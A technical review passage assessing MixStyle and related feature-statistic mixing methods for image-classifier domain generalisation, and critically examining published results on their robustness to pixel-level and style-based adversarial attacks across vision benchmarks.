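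The gain also depends on which images are paired. Mixing within a single domain raised PACS accuracy by 0.9 points, to 80.4%. Drawing random pairs from all three source domains added another 2.4 points, and making every pair cross domains added 0.9 more. Style therefore varies usefully even within a domain, but most of the benefit on PACS came from having several visibly different domains to mix.

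Another experiment gave MixStyle unlabelled images from the target domain. This makes it domain adaptation, so the scores are not comparable with those above. The baseline was FixMatch, which trains a network on its own confident predictions for unlabelled images. Adding MixStyle raised the PACS average from 90.3% to 92.6%. Nearly all of the gain came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 80.2% to 88.9%. Accuracy on each of the other three domains changed by less than a point. Mixing in statistics from real sketches seems to have helped with the domain least like the others.

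### When more than style changes

MixStyle improves accuracy much less on Office-Home, a dataset of about 15,500 images of household and office objects in 65 classes. Its four domains are artistic images, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. Average accuracy rose from 64.7% to 65.5%, entirely because of clip art, where accuracy rose from 49.4% to 53.4%. Accuracy on each of the other three domains fell by 0.1 to 0.3 points. Requiring each mixed pair to come from different domains, which had helped on PACS, reduced the average to 64.8%.

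Zhou and colleagues suggest that the Office-Home domains differ more in viewpoint than in style, and that MixStyle may be less effective against rotation and other geometric changes. Its gain on Office-Home was also small when labels were scarce. With ten labelled images per class from each source domain, it gained 0.3 points, compared with more than six on PACS.

Aerial photographs provide one of the cleaner independent tests. Almouradi and Aptoula trained networks on two of three datasets and tested them on the third. The task was to identify which of six things, such as buildings, cars and water, each picture contained. Every method used the same ResNet-50 and optimiser settings, and each had 20 trials to tune its own parameters without access to the target data. The scores are mean average precision, which here measures how well the network ranks pictures that contain each object above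 those that don't.

| Held-out dataset | Plain network | MixStyle | EFDMix | CSU | Trained on the target dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCM | 72.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 76.1 | 96.7 |
| AID | 77.5 | 76.8 | 76.9 | 78.2 | 92.5 |
| DFC15 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 51.9 | 56.3 | 97.2 |
| Average | 66.5 | 69.5 | 69.0 | 70.2 | 95.4 |

MixStyle's average gain of 3.0 points is close to its gain on PACS, but only the improvement on UCM is clear. The UCM score rose by 6.7 points, with a standard deviation across five runs of 1.2 for both MixStyle and the plain network. On DFC15, the gain of 3.1 points was smaller than the standard deviation of either method (4.0 for MixStyle and 6.2 for the plain network). The small loss on AID was also within the variation between runs. Almouradi and Aptoula note that AID already combines images from many sensors, so its styles overlap more with the training data.

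The DFC15 average also hides large changes in both directions. Scores rose from 13.5 to 25.4 for trees and from 43.7 to 54.7 for ships, but fell from 42.3 to 36.3 for cars. A difference in scale may have contributed, since changing a channel's mean and standard deviation doesn't change the size of the cars in a training image. Each DFC15 tile covers about 30 metres of ground, compared with about 77 metres in UCM and at least 300 metres in AID. After resizing to the network's input of 224 × 224 pixels, a car 4.5 metres long spans about 34 pixels in DFC15, 13 in UCM and at most 3 in AID.

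A network trained on the target dataset scored 95.4 on average, so MixStyle closed only about a tenth of the gap between that and plain training. EFDMix, which matches the whole distribution of feature values, did no better on average than MixStyle. CSU, whose noise can take the statistics outside the range of the training images, had the highest average of the three. Almouradi and Aptoula's best region-by-region method reached 71.5. However, they adjusted the settings of some of their own variants by hand after the automatic search, so the comparison slightly favours their methods.

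### Scanners, heart recordings and tissue stains

The recent test that best isolates MixStyle's effect on medical images found no benefit, although MixStyle seems well suited to them because a new scanner often changes contrast and texture. Batool and colleagues trained a three-dimensional network on brain scans of 4,647 people to distinguish normal cognition, mild impairment and Alzheimer's disease. They then tested it on three outside groups, ADNI, AIBL and OASIS-3. Their main measure was macro-F1, which averages the F1 score over the classes. F1 combines the share of a class that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are right.

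| Outside group | Plain network | MixStyle | MixStyle with skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | 0.508 | 0.476 | 0.519 |
| AIBL | 0.575 | 0.538 | 0.629 |
| OASIS-3 | 0.534 | 0.518 | 0.540 |

MixStyle scored below the plain network on all three groups, but these are averages of only three runs, which seem to have been lucky ones for the plain network. Over ten runs, the plain network averaged 0.487, 0.557 and 0.505, and the last is below MixStyle's score. The experiment provides no evidence that MixStyle helped and only weak evidence that it did harm.

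The set-up also put MixStyle at a disadvantage, because all the training scans came from one research collection and it could not mix styles across collections. On PACS, mixing within one domain raised the score by less than a point. The groups also differ in their patients as well as their scanners, and restyling the images cannot correct for differences in patients. People with mild impairment make up 25% of the training group, 53% of ADNI and 4% of OASIS-3.

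Over ten runs, the skewness version outperformed the plain network by 0.027 on ADNI, 0.053 on AIBL and 0.034 on OASIS-3. The first two differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But this version also mixed styles more aggressively than the MixStyle baseline. It was active on 90% of training passes instead of 50%, and it drew its weights from Beta(0.7, 0.7), which produces intermediate styles far more often than the baseline's Beta(0.1, 0.1). The improvement may therefore come partly from stronger mixing.

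Electrocardiograms (ECGs) record the heart's electrical activity, and they differ between hospitals and devices. In *HeartBeatAI*, Gupta, Panwar and Roy (2026) combined 42,555 ECGs from four datasets, training their systems on three datasets and testing on the fourth. Their intermediate system was a plain network with two additions, features from several layers and softened training labels. The full system added MixStyle and a component that reweights channels, both at once. The scores are macro-F1 over heart-rhythm classes.

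| Held-out dataset | Plain network | Intermediate system | Full system with MixStyle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| CPSC2018 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Georgia | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| PTB-XL | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

The average rises by 0.16 from the intermediate to the full system, but almost all of the increase comes from the Chapman dataset. Without it, the average rises from 0.45 to 0.46.

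The Chapman result looks unreliable. Its recordings contain only two of the seven classes, normal rhythm and atrial fibrillation. Gupta and colleagues report that the full system had an F1 of 0.93 for atrial fibrillation, 0.20 above the plain network, which must therefore have scored 0.73. The plain network's average F1 over the two classes must then be at least 0.36, but the table gives 0.16. If the average covered all seven classes, with the five absent ones counted as zero, the full system could average at most 0.29, but the table gives 0.87. The table's two scores therefore cannot be averages over the same classes. The full system also had lower accuracy on Chapman than the plain network, 69% against 76%.

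Even without this problem, the design cannot separate the effect of MixStyle from that of the channel reweighting. The full system recognised atrial fibrillation, which affects the rhythm of the whole recording, fairly well across hospitals. It did badly on some abnormalities that show up in the shape of a single beat. For premature ventricular contractions in the Georgia data, its F1 was about 0.03, although that dataset has only 17 examples of them. Gupta and colleagues conclude that matching overall statistics does not align fine local shapes. This is consistent with a layer that only shifts and rescales each channel.

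*FedStain* (Zhang, Zhang and Sun, 2026) also compares which statistics to mix, using images of stained tissue. It uses federated learning, in which hospitals train copies of a model on their own slides and share the model's weights instead of the slides. The hospitals share summary statistics too, so that each can mix in styles from the others. On tumour images from four scanners, with one scanner held out at a time, average accuracy was 84.7% when hospitals shared means and standard deviations and 88.1% when they shared skewness and kurtosis.

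Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the lopsided, heavy-tailed distribution of real stains, but the MixStyle step in their published algorithm does not reproduce those shapes. It normalises each channel, multiplies it by the mixed kurtosis and adds the mixed skewness. These become the channel's new standard deviation and mean, respectively, and the shape of its distribution stays the same. The gain may instead come from a larger disturbance of the features, or from the other parts of the system that use the shared statistics. The comparison doesn't show what MixStyle itself contributed, because every version used some form of mixing, along with other augmentation and extra training objectives.

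### Driving scenes, transformers and object detection

Studies of full style transfer help show which styles are worth mixing in and whether the idea works beyond convolutional networks. In *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization*, Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026) trained networks on street scenes from a video game and tested them on three sets of real street photographs. The networks assigned each pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road, car or sky. The score for each class is the overlap between its predicted and true areas divided by their combined area, and the overall score is the average over the classes.

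AdaIN and its decoder restyled the training images before training began, so the networks trained on whole restyled pictures instead of features altered by MixStyle. With ResNet-18, plain training scored 23.1. Restyling each image to match one of 10,000 paintings raised the score to 32.5, and a fuller recipe that used several styles per image, kept some original images and randomly distorted colours reached 34.4.

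The number of styles made a large difference. With 15 paintings, style transfer performed about as well as simple random changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Repainting each image three times from the same 15 paintings helped less than moving to the larger pool. With 10,000 paintings, texture complexity made no measurable difference, and simple, medium and complex textures all scored between 32.1 and 32.2.

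Paintings also worked better as a source of styles than the real street photographs used in the tests, so variety seems to have mattered more than resemblance to the target. Other game images did fairly well, but their results varied more between runs. This last condition is the closest to MixStyle, which can only draw on styles in its own training data.

Eisenhardt and colleagues then compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S16, a vision transformer of similar size. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and learns which patches to combine, instead of sliding small filters across the image as ResNet-50 does.

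| Training | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S16 transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 31.5 | 35.1 |
| Colour distortion only | 37.9 | 36.5 |
| Full recipe with style transfer | 40.7 | 40.0 |

The full recipe still helped the transformer, but by 4.9 points instead of 9.2. Colour distortion alone produced about 70% of the improvement for ResNet-50 and 27% for the transformer, whose score it lowered on two of the three test sets. Eisenhardt and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that transformers rely less on texture. They tested one small transformer and repainted whole images, so their results support style randomisation in transformers more than adding a MixStyle layer to one.

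Style transfer can also remove information that the task needs. For a ResNet-50 with a different output stage, the full recipe raised the score for roads from 44.6 to 80.2, but raised traffic lights only from 28.6 to 32.0 and lowered trains from 3.5 to 2.8. Eisenhardt and colleagues warn that repainting can degrade small objects and make classes that differ mainly in texture hard to tell apart.

Small objects are a particular concern in object detection, where a model has to find each object as well as name it. In their 2026 review, Hofmeijer and colleagues conclude that methods developed for classification often fall short in detection. They cite Zhu and colleagues, who found that aligning whole-image features across domains brought limited gains because background dominates most images. MixStyle may have the same weakness, since its statistics also average over the whole image. But the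 review also cites Fan and colleagues, who reported significantly better detection on new domains when they randomly rescaled each image's feature statistics in the first few layers. This agrees with the preference for early layers in the PACS experiments.

Large-scale pretraining helps with domain shift but does not solve it. According to Hofmeijer and colleagues, detectors built on vision transformers and pretrained on very large datasets cope well with new domains, but their performance there drops substantially when the training set is smaller. Large general-purpose models also lose accuracy on unfamiliar data in specialised fields, as did the pathology models that Carloni and colleagues tested across six scanners.

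Some newer methods use models pretrained jointly on images and text to alter an image's features according to a written description, such as rain or night-time. Developers can therefore ask for a style that no training image has, which MixStyle does not allow. Hofmeijer and colleagues caution that these methods may work poorly for thermal cameras and other sensors, because the underlying models learned mainly from ordinary colour images.

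### What a held-out domain can show

A leave-one-domain-out score is an average over images from a few fixed collections, and it can mislead in either direction. On Office-Home, the average hid small losses on three of the four domains. In the ECG study, nearly all of the apparent gain came from one doubtful result.

For someone worried about failure, accuracy on the weakest domain is a better guide than the average, and MixStyle often improves it. With random pairs, it raised accuracy on the plain network's worst domain by 4.6 points on PACS, 4.7 on Digits-DG and 4.0 on Office-Home, more than the average gain in each case. On the aerial photographs, the worst dataset and the average improved by about the same amount, but on the brain scans, the score on the weakest group fell.

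But the hardest of three or four test collections may be much easier than the worst data a model could meet. The MixStyle network misclassified 26% of the PACS sketches, though nobody had chosen them to be hard for it. Someone free to choose which sketch to submit could pick one that the network misclassifies, without altering any pixels. Average accuracy also gives an image the same weight whether it appears by chance or because someone has found that the model misclassifies it.

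Synthetic test images can make the evaluation more demanding. In their review, Hofmeijer and colleagues describe experiments that vary only one factor, such as fog, blur or lighting. Other experiments generate conditions that are rare in ordinary test sets. These tests can show which change causes a failure and how severe the change has to be. But their designers still choose the conditions in advance, and Hofmeijer and colleagues warn that more variety in training does not guarantee coverage of the conditions a model will face in use.

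An attacker uses the model's responses to choose the next input. A network can gain several points of accuracy on unfamiliar sketches without becoming harder to attack this way, so measuring MixStyle's effect on attacks requires running attacks.

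## Tests with pixel attacks

Literature searches found no white-box pixel attack on a network trained with MixStyle, pAdaIN, MoEx, DSU or EFDMix, although such a test may exist. Li and colleagues tested DSU on new styles, new scenes, a shift from synthetic to real images, and corrupted pixels, but not on attacks. The available evidence comes from related methods, and most of it suggests that MixStyle would give little or no protection.

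### Style mixing under one-step and repeated attacks

StyleMix is the method closest to MixStyle that has published white-box scores. It uses AdaIN to blend the content and style of two training images, and also blends their labels. *AlignMixup* (2021) introduced a competing method and attacked networks trained with each. *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (2023) lists the results beside those of other methods.

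The tests used two attacks. The weaker one, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full limit ε in the direction that raises the error:

z = x + ε × sign(gradient of L with respect to x)

PGD takes several smaller steps instead. According to *AlignMixup*, FGSM could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range, and PGD by up to 4/255. The table shows the robust accuracy of an 18-layer network, in percent.

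| Training method | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, FGSM | CIFAR-100, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleMix | 20.0 | 1.9 | 19.4 | 1.7 |
| StyleCutMix | 42.3 | 2.2 | 22.6 | 8.2 |
| AugMix | 41.8 | 1.8 | 20.9 | 3.7 |
| AlignMixup | 45.2 | 4.7 | 25.9 | 9.6 |

PGD did far more damage than FGSM, even with half the perturbation limit. Under PGD, none of the four networks reached 5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would get 10%. StyleMix was also the weakest of the four under FGSM. It restyles whole images and mixes labels, which MixStyle does not, so this result only suggests how MixStyle might perform.

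The gap between the two attacks matters because many papers on data augmentation have relied on FGSM. *mixup* (2017), which introduced Mixup, reported that a network trained with it was 2.7 times as robust to white-box FGSM as a plain one, but neither network withstood the repeated version of the attack. *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020) found that, of the augmentations it compared on CIFAR-10, Mixup carried the highest risk under PGD.

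*Region Mixup* (2024) limits its white-box test to FGSM, a single-step attack, arguing that PGD, a multi-step attack, is strong enough to make any improvement practically irrelevant. But an attacker can also use PGD, so an improvement that disappears under it offers little security.

Even an FGSM score can be hard to interpret. *DiffuseMix* (2024), which augments training data with a diffusion model, reports error rates under FGSM of 17.38% on CIFAR-100 and 34.53% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 17.50% and 34.23% without any attack. The error rate on CIFAR-100 was therefore very slightly lower under attack. Because the attack apparently had almost no effect, these results can't show that the defence works.

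### Resampling feature statistics as a defence

The study closest to MixStyle's mechanism is *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness* (Wang and colleagues, 2025). Wang and colleagues compared the feature statistics of ordinary and attacked images and found that attacks shift the means and standard deviations. They built a module, FSU, to undo the shift. Like DSU, it gives each channel a new mean and standard deviation, based on the batch statistics plus Gaussian noise. The setting α controls the noise in the mean, and β controls the noise in the standard deviation.

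Unlike MixStyle, FSU stays on after training, resampling the statistics both while the attacker computes gradients and when the network makes its prediction. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, it raised accuracy under PGD from 5.3% to 69.0%, and the network still classified 91.6% of unaltered images correctly. Training took about two hours, compared with about 45 hours for TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training.

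An ablation on MNIST is directly relevant to MixStyle. Wang and colleagues switched FSU on at different stages and attacked a small network, LeNet-5, with FGSM. When they used FSU only in training, the network did about as well as one without it. They consider this unsurprising, because resampling the statistics of clean images gives the network no information about attacks. The network did much better when FSU was also active during the attack and the prediction.

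MixStyle is active only during training, so the ablation suggests that it would do little against pixel attacks. But handwritten digits vary much less in style than the pictures in PACS, and LeNet-5 is far smaller than the networks in which developers use MixStyle. The same ablation on PACS would be much more informative.

The paper's supporting theory is less persuasive. One proof assumes that, for a model that is already fairly robust, every attacked image is a weighted average of clean images. This is a demanding condition for images with thousands of pixel values. Most clean images are probably corners of the set of possible averages, and a small change in almost any direction moves a corner outside that set.

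### How random draws mislead an attack

The 69.0% accuracy was measured under one particular attack, and randomness at test time can make an attack fail even when damaging perturbations exist. FSU draws different statistics each time the attack computes a gradient, so each gradient is for a slightly different network.

Suppose raising a pixel's value increases the loss in 60% of the draws and reduces it by the same amount in the other 40%. An attacker should raise it. An attack that uses one draw per step chooses the right direction only 60% of the time. Over ten steps of ε/10, it takes on average six steps forward and four back, so it covers a fifth of the permitted distance. If it instead averages the gradient over 100 draws before each step, it chooses the wrong direction less than 2% of the time and covers about 96% of the distance, even though the network is equally vulnerable in both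 cases.

Such averaging is called expectation over transformation, and *MixedNUTS* (2024) lists it among the stronger methods for testing defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* used it to defeat defences that relied on randomness. *Mixup Inference* (2019) applied the idea to its own defence, which mixes each input with randomly chosen images before classifying it. The attack repeated the random choice several times within every PGD step and averaged the resulting perturbations. The paper reported that the defence still improved accuracy under this attack. Wang and colleagues describe no comparable averaging for FSU.

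Random predictions also give an attacker several chances. If an altered image fools the network on one draw in five, and each submission gets a fresh draw, ten submissions have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Averaging over single submissions would put the attack's success rate for this image at 20%.

FSU's reliance on batches is also a practical problem, because it computes its statistics from the batch. Wang and colleagues tested images in batches of 1,000, but a face-recognition lock usually receives one picture at a time, so it would need another source for those statistics. A busy online service could form batches, but each customer's answer would then depend partly on other people's pictures.

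### Reading the FSU results

Some of the published scores suggest that the attacks were too weak. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for FSU and four adversarially trained networks. BIM is a repeated form of FGSM that starts from the original image, while PGD normally starts from a random point within the limit.

| Network | No attack | FGSM | BIM, 10 steps | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
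| FSU, no adversarial training | 91.6 | 81.1 | 70.8 | 69.0 |
| TRADES | 85.8 | 68.8 | 64.4 | 70.8 |
| AT-AWP | 84.8 | 58.9 | 55.2 | 63.3 |
| MAIL-TRADES | 84.0 | 56.0 | 52.9 | 60.8 |
| MLCATWP | 85.1 | 58.9 | 57.7 | 66.0 |

PGD did less damage than FGSM to all four adversarially trained networks, although it should do more because it can adjust its direction after each step. With TRADES, accuracy was 70.8% under PGD and 68.8% under FGSM.

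The step size may explain this. Ten steps of ε/10 add up to ε, which is just enough to reach the limit from the original image. But a random starting point may lie on the wrong side of the original, and then ten steps are too few. If the starting points are spread evenly over the permitted range and every step goes in the right direction, a pixel value ends on average only three-quarters of the way from the original to the limit, whereas FGSM reaches the limit in one step.

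Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They attacked MAIL-TRADES again with more steps of the same relative size. Its accuracy fell from 60.8% with ten steps to 51.5% with 20, and then only to 50.4% with 100. The ten-step attack evidently overstated this network's robustness by about ten points. FSU's headline score also comes from a ten-step attack. That attack reduced the plain network to 5.3%, so the small number of steps cannot account for the whole difference between the two networks, but the noise in FSU makes a ten-step attack even less reliable.

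The gains look larger under a different attack, C&W (named after Carlini and Wagner), which searches for the smallest change that causes an error. Adding FSU at test time raised accuracy under C&W from 0.4% to 63.8% for the TRADES network and from 0.1% to 81.0% for AT-AWP. But Wang and colleagues set the attack's confidence to zero, so it looked for images only just on the wrong side of the network's decision boundary. A fresh random draw of FSU's noise can easily move such an image back, and an attacker who knew about the noise would push the image further across.

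On MNIST, TRADES with FSU scored 99.4% under C&W and 99.2% with no attack. An attacker could always submit the original image, so accuracy under attack should not exceed accuracy without an attack, apart from small differences between random draws. Wang and colleagues call the effect "a phenomenon worth investigating in the future".

They tested the most powerful attacks on adversarially trained networks, because naturally trained ones "are not robust enough against powerful attacks". They fine-tuned MAIL-TRADES with FSU for 20 epochs, using 15 combinations of α and β. The results with β fixed at 1 show the effect of adding more noise to the means.

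| Fine-tuning | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 50.4 | 46.8 |
| FSU, α = 0.1 | 52.0 | 50.7 | 47.1 |
| FSU, α = 0.3 | 52.6 | 51.4 | 47.1 |
| FSU, α = 0.5 | 52.8 | 51.7 | 47.0 |
| FSU, α = 0.7 | 53.0 | 51.5 | 46.0 |
| FSU, α = 0.9 | 52.3 | 51.1 | 45.4 |

Accuracy under AutoAttack barely changed, ranging from 45.4% to 47.1% across all 15 combinations, and in seven of them it was lower than before fine-tuning. As α rose from 0.1 to 0.7, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose by a percentage point while accuracy under AutoAttack fell by a percentage point. A developer who tuned α with PGD alone would have chosen a setting that made the network slightly more vulnerable to AutoAttack.

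AutoAttack is more demanding partly because its four attacks fail in different ways. Croce and Hein point out that two attacks can have similar success rates but succeed on different images, and AutoAttack counts an image as safe only if it survives all four. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that uninformative gradients do not affect Square Attack, the black-box attack in the set, which uses random search. The same paper describes another way to get around such gradients by computing the attack on a substitute model and transferring the result.

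Wang and colleagues explain the small improvement differently. Part of AutoAttack is targeted, meaning it pushes an image towards each wrong class in turn. Feature statistics summarise an image in a few numbers and lose information about direction in the network's feature space. Wang and colleagues conclude that FSU has limits against targeted attacks but is "universally effective" against untargeted ones, which succeed with any wrong answer.

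The first half of this explanation fits the mathematics of feature statistics, since correcting a channel's mean and standard deviation leaves the rest of its spatial pattern unchanged. The second half fits the paper's results less well, because ordinary PGD is untargeted, and with 100 steps the best of the 15 combinations improved on the original network by only 1.3 points. The large improvements came against short attacks or attacks that stop as soon as they cross the boundary. An untargeted attack with many steps, averaged over many draws, would show whether the naturally trained network keeps anything close to 69%.

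Long running times may be one reason such tests are rare. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) observes that AutoAttack often takes longer to run than the model took to train. Researchers still generally accept the need for AutoAttack, and *RegMix* (2025), which presents a new form of adversarial training, describes it as a widely used benchmark.

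MixStyle itself would be easier to test than FSU, because it is inactive at test time and leaves no random draws to average over.

### Methods for unseen domains under attack

Several other domain-generalisation methods have been tested against white-box attacks, and nearly all failed completely. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Out-of-distribution Generalization Models*, Zou and Liu (2023) trained ResNet-50 networks on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home, holding out one domain at a time. They then attacked images from the held-out domain with a perturbation limit of 4/255. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent.

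| Training method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MLDG | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| CDANN | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VREx | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| RSC | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MAT | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| LDAT | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Adversarial training | 47.6 | 41.8 | 29.8 |
| RDANN | 48.0 | 43.9 | 27.4 |

The methods that failed use quite different strategies. MLDG simulates a change of domain during training, CDANN makes the features of different domains alike, and VREx is designed to equalise the losses across domains. RSC suppresses the features the network relies on most, which makes it the most similar of these to MixStyle. MAT and LDAT use a kind of adversarial training, but their perturbations are designed to improve accuracy on new domains and did not protect the network against an attacker's pixel changes.

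MixStyle was not in the comparison. It would have to behave very differently from all six methods to achieve a useful score, and nothing in its design gives a strong reason to expect that. It might still make a slight difference that this test could not detect. If one network fails at a change of 0.5/255 and another at 1/255, both score zero at 4/255. Measuring the smallest change that fools each network would reveal the difference, and FAB, one of AutoAttack's components, already searches for that change.

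Two studies of other augmentation methods report some benefit on PACS. *Cross Domain Generative Augmentation* (2023) used a diffusion model to create extra training images from photographs, paintings and cartoons, then attacked the held-out sketches with FGSM and PGD. Networks trained with these extra images classified the attacked sketches more accurately than networks trained with Mixup or conventional augmentation. Part of this advantage could come from recognising more sketches even before the attack.

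*Learning to Augment via Implicit Differentiation for Domain Generalization* (2022) presents a method that learns which image changes to apply during training. The method substantially lowered the success rate of FGSM, while Cutout and CutMix, which blank out or replace patches, did not. A version of the method that altered the images' frequencies did better than one that altered their pixels directly. The paper suggests this is because attacks tend to concentrate their changes in the middle and high frequencies, so augmentation there is more similar to an attack. However, Mixup also looked robust against FGSM in 2017.

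### Whether robustness carries over to a new domain

Adversarial training produced nearly all the robustness on unseen domains in Zou and Liu's comparison. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, studied in more detail how this robustness transfers to new domains. They trained ResNet-50 networks on several domains, giving equal weight to the loss on ordinary images and on images altered by a five-step PGD attack. The attack's perturbation limit was 2/255, half of Zou and Liu's.

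They used the three datasets above, plus TerraIncognita (wildlife photographs from cameras in different places) and Camelyon17 (tissue images from different hospitals). The first four columns of figures give accuracy on the unseen domain. The last two give the share of correct answers that survived AutoAttack in adversarially trained networks (robust accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy).

| Dataset | Plain training, no attack | Plain training, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, AutoAttack | Share surviving, training domains | Share surviving, unseen domain |
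|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 80.2 | 0.3 | 75.3 | 56.7 | 82% | 75% |
| Office-Home | 58.9 | 0.0 | 52.2 | 34.0 | 73% | 65% |
| VLCS | 74.6 | 0.0 | 69.2 | 47.1 | 74% | 68% |
| TerraIncognita | 44.1 | 0.0 | 27.5 | 4.0 | 74% | 14% |
| Camelyon17 | 93.6 | 0.1 | 91.4 | 61.0 | 87% | 67% |

On PACS, Office-Home and VLCS, robustness carried over well to the new domain, and most of the decline came from the network making more mistakes there even without an attack. On TerraIncognita, robustness largely collapsed. The network recognised 27.5% of the animals at a new location, but an attacker could overturn six out of seven of those correct answers, leaving 4.0% accuracy under attack. The equivalent figure at the original locations was 52.9%, so a developer who measured robustness only there would have missed the collapse.

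The plain networks had the highest ordinary accuracy on every unseen domain but almost no resistance to attack, so a network can have one kind of robustness without the other. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on the unseen domain in all five datasets, by 2 to 17 points. Alhamoud and colleagues found this surprising, because earlier work had linked adversarial training to greater reliance on shape, which should help with new styles. Even on PACS, where domains differ mainly in style, the adversarially trained network was five points less accurate. These results weaken the case that relying on shape improves both kinds of robustness.

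Taori and colleagues had found a similarly weak connection between artificial and natural changes. The choice of adversarial-training method also matters. *Generalist++* (2025) tested several methods on images with artificial corruptions, such as noise and blur. With an 18-layer network, standard adversarial training and a variant called SCORE had almost the same accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, 75.2% and 74.0%. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, standard adversarial training reached 41.4% and SCORE reached 19.6%.

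Zou and Liu derived a bound that helps explain when robustness should carry over. Leaving out terms for the network's complexity and the number of examples, it has this form:

adversarial error on the new domain ≤ average adversarial error on the training domains + disagreement between the training domains + distance from the new domain to the nearest mixture of training domains

Here the disagreement and the distance both measure how much the worst-case loss can differ between domains, for any network of the chosen type. RDANN, in the last row of their table, tries to reduce the first two terms together. The bound is useless for a plainly trained network. In the study by Alhamoud and colleagues, such a network had an adversarial error of about 98% on its own PACS training domains, so the first term alone is high enough to allow almost total failure. Feature-statistic mixing might bring the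 domains closer together, but that cannot compensate for such a high first term.

The distance term had a visible effect on RotatedMNIST, where each domain contains digits rotated by a different angle, from 0° to 75°. When Zou and Liu held out one of the middle angles, which are on average 27° from the others, RDANN's accuracy under PGD was above 95%. When they held out the two extreme angles in turn, which are on average 45° from the others, it was 90.8% and 89.0%.

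Visual similarity between domains is a less reliable predictor of how well robustness carries over. Alhamoud and colleagues used a standard score for comparing sets of images to measure how much each PACS domain resembled the other three. Photographs were the least similar to the rest, yet robustness carried over to them best.

That comparison used guarantees rather than attacks. The technique, randomised smoothing, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If the network gives the leading class with probability p₁ and any other class with probability at most p₂, the answer cannot change for any perturbation smaller than

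R = (s / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

where s is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With s = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is about 0.32. This is the total distance over all the pixels. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, it allows each value to change by only about a fifth of one step out of 255.

Like FSU, smoothing uses randomness at test time, but its guarantee holds even if an attacker finds the right gradient. Alhamoud and colleagues estimated the probabilities from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. On PACS, the largest pixel change the guarantee covered was, on average, only about 6% smaller on an unseen domain than on the training domains. Certified accuracy fell four times as much on images from an unseen hospital as on PACS.

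Methods from domain generalisation can improve resistance to attacks if the training domains are attacks. Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, treated each type of attack as a domain and trained the network to be about equally robust to all of them. They used Risk Extrapolation, the approach behind VREx, which had not protected networks in Zou and Liu's test, where the domains were kinds of picture. Against combinations of attacks, accuracy rose from 3.4% with the best existing method to 25.9% on MNIST, and from 16.9% to 23.5% on CIFAR-10. The benefit extended to types of attack not used in training, although the network still misclassified about three-quarters of the attacked images.

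## Attacks that change style, and training against them

MixStyle should be most likely to protect against attacks that change feature statistics, because it varies those statistics in training. But there is little evidence that it protects even against these. In the most direct experiment, a style attack still succeeded 73% of the time against a network trained on that attack. Other researchers have trained on harmful styles in several ways, but mainly to improve accuracy under natural shift.

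### Searching for a harmful style

Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020) turned style transfer into an attack in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*. They used the first layers of an existing network, VGG-19, to convert an image into features. They then trained a decoder, using pairs of images from the same class, to convert altered features back into a natural-looking picture. They assumed that two images of the same class, such as two pictures of dogs, differ mainly in style.

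The attacker then changes each channel with two multipliers, s for the standard deviation and m for the mean:

new value = s × (old value − μ) + m × μ

When the attacker would accept any wrong answer, both multipliers had to stay between about 0.67 and 1.5. With s and m both at 1.5, the channel 2, 2, 6, 6 from the earlier example becomes 3, 3, 9, 9. Equal values stay equal, as they do under MixStyle. But the attacker sets the multipliers separately for every channel and uses a gradient search to find a combination that makes the classifier err. The search also penalises altered features that the decoder cannot reproduce faithfully, which helps preserve the picture's content. The attacker then submits the decoded picture like any other image.

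A second version of the attack is even closer to MixStyle. The attacker collects several example images, can give the target any weighted average of their statistics, and looks for the most harmful one. If the examples are the original image and one partner, these averages include every mixture MixStyle could make from that pair at the same layer. Xu and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly.

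The altered pictures usually look natural. In one study, 110 participants saw an original and an attacked image for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. They chose the attacked image 41.9% of the time, not far below the 50% expected if they could not tell the two apart.

### Defences built for pixel changes

The attack defeated networks that adversarial training had made fairly robust to PGD. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the "decoder only" column, the images passed through the encoder and decoder without a style change.

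| Dataset and defence | No attack | PGD | Decoder only | Style attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, Adaption | 84.84 | 52.84 | 84.81 | 2.56 |
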